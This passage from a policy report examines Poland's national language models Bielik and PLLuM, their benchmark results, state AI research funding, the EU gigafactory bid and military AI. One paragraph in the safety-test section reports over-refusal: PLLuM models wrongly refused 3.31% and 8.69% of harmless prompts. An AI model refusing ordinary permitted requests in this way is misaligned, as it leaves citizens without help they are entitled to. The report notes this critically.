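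This further training used 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages, about five times as many as the previous version. Polish made up 54% of the documents and English about 20%, and the collection included the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. The team then trained the model on 20 million instructions and dialogues, some generated by AI, and on 143,000 problems with answers that software could check. PLLuM's instruction set was much smaller, with 77,574 examples, but people had written or adapted about half of them.

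Bielik's approach to copyright is also more permissive. Its training text includes protected works, but SpeakLeash excludes any source that reserves its rights in its terms of use or in signals to web crawlers. If an owner objects later, SpeakLeash removes the text from the data for future versions, but models already trained on it don't change. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text mining on roughly these terms. Poland added the rule to its own law in 2024, and PLLuM's legal analysis discusses an earlier draft. PLLuM's open models protect authors better because the consortium needs permission before it uses their work, while Bielik gets far more text because authors have to object to keep theirs out.

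SpeakLeash released another version, Bielik 11B v3.1, in November 2026. It handles 56 languages, according to Malinowski's *Bielik rozumie już 56 języków. Polski model AI jest teraz znacznie potężniejszy* (2026). It has the same number of parameters as before, but users can now switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland’s Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026). It can also plan tasks and use external tools, and its scores on tests of these abilities rose by as much as 45 percentage points, according to eGospodarka.pl's *Bielik 3.1*.

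Rzeczpospolita's *Polski model AI chce wejść do europejskiej czołówki. Twórcy ujawniają plany* (2026) reported that the foundation's president, Sebastian Kondracki, now plans a model about ten times larger. It would probably give better answers, but it would be harder to adopt because, unlike the current model, it would not fit on a consumer graphics card.

### What the developers' tests found

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the two teams, and PLLuM's published results concern models from early 2025. In one test, Kocoń and colleagues had a Llama model compare chatbots' answers with reference answers on seven criteria. PLLuM-12B averaged 0.820 and Bielik v2.3 averaged 0.744, but Bielik scored clearly higher on factual accuracy, 0.882 to 0.756, and slightly higher on correct Polish, 0.983 to 0.978.

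PLLuM leads overall largely because four of the seven criteria measure how a model handles harmful requests or whether it refuses harmless ones. Many of the reference answers also came from PLLuM's instruction data, which may have favoured models that had learned its style. For an office that wants correct answers to ordinary questions, Bielik's lead on accuracy matters more than the average score.

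A second test used an essay task from the *matura*, Poland's school-leaving exam, which requires references to Polish literature. Experts marked ten essays from each of four models:

| Model | Language and factual errors | Polish references | Foreign references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| PLLuM-8x7B | 20 | 16 | 9 |
| Bielik v2.3 | 34 | 3 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 4 | 12 |

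The PLLuM team concluded that its model wrote as well as the top multilingual models and knew more about Polish culture. The claim about culture is fair, but PLLuM made more than twice as many errors as GPT-4. Ten essays on a single exam task are also too few to rank the models reliably.

PLLuM did best at the job the ministry wanted it for, answering questions from official documents. In one of the 100 test questions, one sibling had spent 4,000 złoty on a grandfather's funeral and another had spent 1,000. To answer correctly, a model had to split the funeral allowance into 3,200 and 800 złoty and cite the right document. The 70-billion-parameter PLLuM scored 89.7% on the test, close to GPT-4.1 at 90.2%. The 8-billion version scored 85.8%, 20 points above the Llama model of the same size. But in a second test, with different questions and an AI judge, the 70-billion PLLuM scored 87.6%, below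 Llama 3.1 70B at 90.3%.

In the safety test, preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, reduced the share of 18,656 dangerous prompts that PLLuM-12B answered harmfully from 77.61% to 1.03%. Mistral's own chat model of the same size answered 21.85% of them harmfully. The training also raised PLLuM-12B's wrongful refusals from 0.62% to 3.31% of harmless prompts. That increase is worthwhile for a public chatbot, but the larger PLLuM-8x7B wrongly refused 8.69%, which would annoy many citizens.

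Ociepa and colleagues tested Bielik v3 against a PLLuM-12B from July 2025 and many foreign models. Their main Polish results were:

| Test | Bielik 11B v3 | PLLuM-12B | Highest score listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish language and culture (PLCC) | 71.83% | 69.67% | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 95.83% |
| Medical specialists' exam | 50.21% | 38.53% | Llama 3.1 405B, 69.20% |
| Implied meaning and trick questions (CPTUB) | 3.73 | 3.67 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 4.29 |
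| Emotional understanding (EQ-Bench) | 71.20 | 55.20 | Mistral Large, 78.07 |
| Exam questions in Polish (INCLUDE) | 69.0 | 60.6 | Bielik, among models of up to 15 billion parameters |
| Polish language tasks (Open PL LLM) | 65.93 | Not listed | Mistral Large, 69.84 |

Bielik also scored 64.8 on INCLUDE across European languages, 82.98 on reading comprehension, 72.45 on a set of English tests and 19.22 on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones. The new version's reading and translation scores rose sharply, but its score for emotional understanding fell from 73.8 to 71.20.

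PLCC is the most useful test for the argument over Polish models. Researchers at OPI, an institute in the PLLuM consortium, created it, so it gave Bielik no built-in advantage. Bielik answered 431 of the 600 questions correctly (71.83%), 13 more than PLLuM and five more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too small a lead to mean much. Its lead was much larger over open models that an office might run instead, such as Gemma 3 27B (47.33%) and Qwen3 32B (37.67%). Polish training clearly helped with Polish culture but helped less with medicine, where Bielik scored about the same as Qwen2.5 14B.

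### Comparisons with newer foreign models

The sceptics' case has grown stronger since those tests. Gemini 3.0 Pro's PLCC score had already shown that a foreign model can answer questions about Poland far better than PLLuM or Bielik. Newer foreign models have also done better on tasks involving pictures.

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (August 2026) evaluated how well models understand images and text, and included versions of Bielik and PLLuM with added image-reading components. On the Polish questions, Bielik scored 40.44% and PLLuM 34.80%, compared with 69.94% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.35% for GPT-5.4. The open Gemma 4 31B, which an office could run without a foreign cloud, reached 72.51% when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3.5 9B, which is smaller than both Polish models, scored 49.54% with reasoning. These results are limited evidence of how the models handle ordinary text, and the Bielik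 tested was built on version 2.6.

The Polish models also did badly on PUMA, OPI's test of 900 tasks, which range from identifying soups in photographs to transcribing a stained, handwritten recipe. Wilkowski (2026), in *Benchmark PUMA*, reported that they could attempt only some categories and did poorly even in those, while leading foreign models did fairly well. OPI is involved in PLLuM, so bias against Polish models is an unlikely explanation. Wilkowski suggested that Poland might do better to develop specialised models for its public offices, researchers and museums than to keep building general-purpose ones.

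Translation between Polish and Silesian, a regional language of southern Poland, provides some support for that idea. *Precision over Scale* (2026) presents a dedicated system that outperformed both open and commercial models, in a study that also tested Bielik and PLLuM. Silesian is an unusually favourable case because large developers have little reason to work on it. Official Polish is a bigger market, and foreign developers are more likely to catch up there.

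No known independent test compares Bielik v3.1 or the newest PLLuM with late-2026 foreign models on Polish text. Such a test should include open foreign models that fit on the same hardware, because those are the realistic alternative for an office that must keep its data in-house. Current evidence supports using Polish models where local knowledge or dialect matters, but gives little reason to prefer them for general work.

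### Where people use the models

PLLuM works in the mObywatel app and in public offices. The app suits it because the assistant can look up answers in official documents instead of relying on what the model learned in training. The consortium's prototype of this approach divided 1,943 government documents into 8,880 passages and searched for the five most relevant to each question. PLLuM then had to answer from those passages alone, cite them, and indicate if they did not contain the answer. In tests, the five passages included the right material about 95% of the time.

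A good search system makes the choice of model less important, because the facts come from the documents. The ministry can also replace PLLuM more easily if a better open model appears. The mObywatel assistant can explain how to apply for a benefit but cannot look into a citizen's own case, because of the ban on processing personal data.

Offices also handle scans, forms and photographs, which the current PLLuM cannot read. NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, said in September that a version that can process images would probably come out by the end of the year, according to Forsal.pl's *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (2026).

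Bielik's users are mainly businesses. InPost, its patron, uses the model in its own app, where it reaches people who would never download one themselves. Other firms run Bielik on their own servers, which lets them keep confidential documents away from outside providers. By June 2026 people had downloaded Bielik models 2.8 million times, according to Bstok.pl's *Polski model AI Bielik wkrótce obsłuży 50 języków* (2026). The number of users could be much lower, because one developer may download several versions, or much higher, because one copy can serve everyone who uses an app.

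## What the state should fund: research, computing power and military AI

The two PLLuM grants totalled about 33 million złoty. By early 2025, IDEAS NCBR, a state-owned AI research company, had cost two and a half times as much, and more than half of its scientists had left. The state has since promised more money for a computing centre and far more for weapons that rely partly on AI.

### IDEAS NCBR under Piotr Sankowski

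The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), a state agency that funds applied research, founded IDEAS NCBR at the end of 2020 and was its only shareholder. According to *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026), an audit by Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK), NCBR argued that Poland's AI specialists were scattered and might leave the country. Ordinary grants end after a few years, so NCBR wanted a permanent centre where experience could build up.

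Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw who had proposed the centre, ran it from 2021. It grew quickly:

| Year | Staff at year's end | Operating costs (million złoty) | Loss (million złoty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 78 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| 2023 | 163 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 2024 | 135 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

By the end of 2024 the company's researchers had written about 130 scientific papers, 64% of the number it had planned. They also submitted 47 applications for outside funding, worth 161.4 million złoty in total. Funders rejected 26 of the applications, which accounted for about 90% of the money requested.

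The scientists' best-known argument for Sankowski was his own record. He was the first Pole to win four grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists across Europe in open competition. Copernicus Festival's *Piotr Sankowski*, a short biography, dates them to 2010, 2015, 2017 and 2023. Three predate IDEAS NCBR, so the grants are better evidence of his standing as a researcher than of what the company achieved.

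### The 2024 leadership crisis

The trouble at IDEAS NCBR began before the competition for Sankowski's job. In February 2024 the science ministry, which was about to take over supervision of NCBR, asked NCBR and its companies not to start anything that would create new costs. IDEAS NCBR stopped recruiting research leaders and doctoral students. Sankowski's term ended in June.

On 19 July the company's supervisory board opened a competition for president. Only two people applied, Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik, who headed a department for AI in cybersecurity at NASK. The board chose Borowik on 25 September, according to IDEAS NCBR (2024).

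Team leaders resigned and researchers wrote open letters. TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry* quoted Sankowski as saying that all the team leaders were outraged. His supporters argued that the company existed for long-term research and should not be judged by early profits. Some also saw a political grab for posts. Marcelina Zawisza, a member of parliament, accused the science ministry of this, although she had run on the same electoral lists as its deputy minister, Maciej Gdula. In an open letter, NCN's *List laureatów Nagród Polityki* (2024), winners of the weekly *Polityka*'s science awards objected to Sankowski's removal and backed an extra 300 million złoty in 2025 for the National Science Centre, which funds basic research.

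Gdula gave the supervisors' case in a Radio Kraków interview, *Posłowie Razem chcieliby być i w klubie koalicyjnym i w opozycji*. He said that the state had created the company to bring products to market, and that in 2023 it had earned 170,000 złoty and lost 29 million. He added that, as a company, it was not subject to the evaluations that other research centres undergo. Sankowski had finished his term and lost a competition, so in Gdula's view nobody had dismissed him.

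Gdula also mentioned arrests connected with NCBR, and the interviewer replied that Sankowski had nothing to do with them. Gdula then cited press reports that the company had rented a flat for people linked to a political party, but said he did not want to accuse anyone. NIK found that IDEAS NCBR had billed a former director of NCBR 22,000 złoty for using a flat and had sued him for the money.

The audit supports Gdula's complaint that the company had not commercialised any research, but it weakens his argument about the company's loss. In its July 2023 plan, NCBR had assumed losses of 40 to 81 million złoty a year through 2028, so the company lost less in 2023 than its owner expected. NCBR also expected income from commercialisation to equal only 0.7% of the 428 million złoty the state was going to invest, so Gdula was holding Sankowski to a target that NCBR had never seriously set. NIK blamed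 NCBR for the low figure, because the company's founding act listed commercialisation among its purposes, alongside research and the training of scientists.

NIK also criticised NCBR for failing to keep the research leaders in September 2024. The company's research division shrank from 120 people at the end of 2023 to 54 by the end of March 2025, and in practice the company could no longer do research. The state had spent 83.5 million złoty on it, and whether or not Borowik was the right choice, the supervisors lost most of what that money had paid for. On 12 December 2025 the company became part of AKCES NCBR, another NCBR subsidiary, according to IDEAS NCBR.

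### The new IDEAS institute

The government gave way within days. On 3 October 2024 Gawkowski and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, announced a new institute led by Sankowski. Wieczorek wanted it running by 1 January 2025, but it started on 15 April.

Rada Ministrów's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025) made IDEAS a research institute instead of a company, which addresses one of Gdula's objections. The digital affairs and defence ministers jointly supervise it. It does civilian AI research, military cybersecurity research and work for public offices. Gawkowski promised salaries that would attract leading Polish scientists, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland launches new research institute to advance AI* (2025).

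The institute has less money than the old company, IDEAS NCBR, which spent 35 million złoty in 2024. It received 20 million for 2025, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie w sprawie wykazu jednostek, którym w 2025 r. przyznano dotacje* (2026). The science ministry (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego) added a subsidy of 1.39 million in a December 2025 notice.

After Sankowski's return, it was still unclear how independent the researchers would be. A supervising minister can add tasks to the institute's plan, and the ministry that orders a piece of research owns the results and decides whether to release them. Standerski (2025) explained this to members of parliament in July 2025, when the institute had been running for 11 weeks and had no long-term strategy or conflict-of-interest rules.

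PIIT, the IT industry's chamber, welcomed the new institute as a constructive way out of the crisis (PIIT, 2024). Four months later it objected to the plans because the 2020 AI Policy had called for a "virtual" institute, a network in which existing research centres would keep their independence (PIIT, 2025). The chamber wanted IDEAS to coordinate such a network rather than draw leading scientists away from universities. Its concern is reasonable in a country with few AI specialists, though the resignations of 2024 suggest that good researchers also follow particular leaders.

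In November 2026 the institute, still under Sankowski, became the only Polish partner in the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a virtual institute whose partners include Oxford, Cambridge and the Swiss federal institutes of technology. The European Commission has set aside €17 million over five years for the laboratory, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). The recognition matters more than the money, which would be about €100,000 a year for each of the 33 partners if split evenly.

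### Public supercomputers and AI factories

Researchers also need machines. Universities and academic computing centres run the main public ones, and the developers of PLLuM and Bielik trained their models on some of them:

| Machine | Where | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helios | Cyfronet, Kraków | 440 Nvidia GH200 |
| Athena | Cyfronet, Kraków | 384 Nvidia A100, an older model |
| LEM | Wrocław University of Science and Technology | 304 Nvidia H100 |

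The EU adds to this through EuroHPC, a partnership with member states and industry that buys supercomputers. It also supports AI factories, centres with a publicly funded supercomputer and specialists who help companies and scientists use it. Poland has two of the EU's 19. EuroHPC selected PIAST in Poznań in March 2025 and Gaia, at Cyfronet in Kraków, that October.

An AI gigafactory is a much larger facility for training and running advanced models. A private consortium designs, finances, builds and operates it, while the EU and member states buy part of its computing time in advance. Those purchases guarantee early income, which makes it easier for the consortium to raise the rest of the money.

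### The gigafactory bid

Poland first bid for an AI gigafactory with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 2025. Evertiq's *Poland in the race for the Baltic AI GigaFactory* (2025) put the project's value at about €3 billion. According to *Baltic AI 'giga' factory*, by Lithuania's Ministry of the Economy and Innovation, the main facility would be in Poland, and the partners also wanted to develop Polish and Baltic language models. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs granted 900,612 złoty for a project office.

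Estonia and Latvia soon withdrew from the coalition, European Newsroom reported, citing Standerski. Lockwood, who has tracked the competing bids, lists both countries in a Nokia-led consortium that plans to build in Finland. Lithuania stayed and put forward a joint proposal with Poland in July 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Lithuania and Poland to jointly develop European AI gigafactory* (2026). Lithuania is now mainly a customer, since it has promised to buy computing power from a Polish facility. Poland was also preparing an agreement with Czechia for each to buy capacity from the other.

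The present bid is for one of four medium-sized gigafactories. Notes from Poland's *Poland enters race to host EU-backed AI gigafactory* (2026) gives its main terms:

- The facility would start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 AI chips and grow to at least 75,000.
- Total investment could exceed 10 billion złoty (€2.3 billion).
- Poland and the EU would each buy 17% of the capacity, and the consortium would sell the remaining two thirds. Poland's commitment lasts five years.
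- The winning consortium would choose the site. The government has identified ten possible locations.

In July 2026 the government approved Poland's participation and pledged €100 million for computing services between 2028 and 2033. Poland may have to pay more, because member states must match EU funding, which for each medium-sized project is up to €100 million in the first phase and €400 million in the second, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). If the project received the maximum in both phases, Poland's share would be €500 million.

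The call for tenders closed on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners around the start of 2027, so Poland does not yet know whether it will get a gigafactory. A winning consortium would have up to 18 months after signing to begin operations.

### Whether Poland needs the capacity

Supporters of the gigafactory first point out that the EU gets more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure from outside the bloc, and Standerski has presented the project as a matter of sovereignty. Poland's 17% share of the first phase alone would add about 4,250 chips, nearly six times as many as Helios and LEM have together.

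A gigafactory in Poland would keep data and access under European law, but this sovereignty would not extend to the hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure that the consortia can get chips, and the gigafactory would still depend on American suppliers for replacements and upgrades.

Demand is harder to judge. Standerski called companies' interest "enormous", but he is promoting the project, and Polish companies have been slow to adopt AI. Most of those that use it can rent computing power from American cloud providers. The consortium would have to compete with them for two thirds of its sales, and for more once the public contracts end. Private investors carry much of that risk, which is a good reason to prefer this model to a wholly public facility, but it also means a consortium could decide the Polish market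 is too small.

Electricity is a further cost. The published terms do not include the facility's power demand, but if each chip and its supporting equipment draw about two kilowatts, the first phase would need about 50 megawatts and the second 150, not counting cooling. Running at full load all year, the larger version would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours, a little under 1% of Poland's electricity consumption. The country can generate that much, but finding a site with a strong enough grid connection by 2028 may be harder. Coal still supplies about half of Poland's power.

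Even the full gigafactory would be small by the standards of the leading AI companies. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's AI data centre in the United States, is planned on the scale of a gigawatt, more than six times the estimate for the Polish facility's second phase. By 2028 the gap will probably be wider. The gigafactory would not let Poland compete with the largest American developers, but it makes sense for adapting models, running them for public offices and training medium-sized ones such as the larger Bielik that SpeakLeash plans.

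### Military AI

Helping to supervise IDEAS is a small part of the defence minister's work on AI. In 2024 the Ministry of National Defence adopted its own AI strategy, which runs to 2039. Under it, the military is to use AI in command, intelligence analysis, cyber defence and uncrewed systems. The Artificial Intelligence Implementation Centre, a unit of the Cyberspace Defence Forces, is responsible for turning these plans into working tools.

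Russia's war on Ukraine is part of the case for funding military AI. Both armies use cheap drones in huge numbers and jam each other's signals, so a drone that can navigate without an operator has a clear advantage. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones.

Poland responded with cheaper defences. That autumn it began to deploy Merops, an American system whose small interceptor drones use AI to navigate when communications are jammed. In January 2026 the ministry signed a contract worth about 15 billion złoty for SAN, an anti-drone system from the state arms group PGZ, the Polish company APS and Norway's Kongsberg. That is roughly 35 times the government's first pledge to the gigafactory. Most of the money is for radars, guns, missiles and vehicles rather than AI,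 but the system needs software that can distinguish small drones from birds and help operators choose a weapon in seconds.

In September 2026 research institutes and more than ten universities founded CESAR, a centre for AI in automation and robotics. Deputy science minister Marek Gzik said the centre would also serve national security by working with military universities, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Centrum CESAR połączy kompetencje jednostek naukowych w zakresie AI, automatyzacji i robotyki* (2026).

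Military AI is subject to looser rules on human control than civilian AI. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and Poland's own Act excludes defence, so KRiBSI cannot inspect them. International humanitarian law still requires Poland to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it, and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. NATO's principles for responsible AI, agreed in 2021, call for human responsibility and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither humanitarian law nor NATO's principles specify how much time or information an operator must have before approving a strike.

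That gap matters most under jamming, because autonomy is most useful when a drone loses its link to the operator, and the operator can then no longer stop an attack. An interceptor aimed at another drone poses a fairly limited danger, mostly from debris or from hitting the wrong aircraft. The case for requiring a person's approval is much stronger for a drone that selects people or vehicles on the ground, since it could kill civilians by mistake.

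Dependence on foreign suppliers is another concern. In October 2025 Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz signed a letter of intent with Palantir, an American company whose software combines intelligence and battlefield data. The letter did not commit Poland to a purchase. Allied armies already use Palantir's tools, and Poland would need years to build an equivalent. But an army that plans its operations on such software depends on the supplier for updates and on the US government's goodwill. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during the war. Polish companies can maintain and change much of SAN. A contract with Palantir would need to secure comparable rights for Poland, including access to the data in a form that another supplier's software could use.
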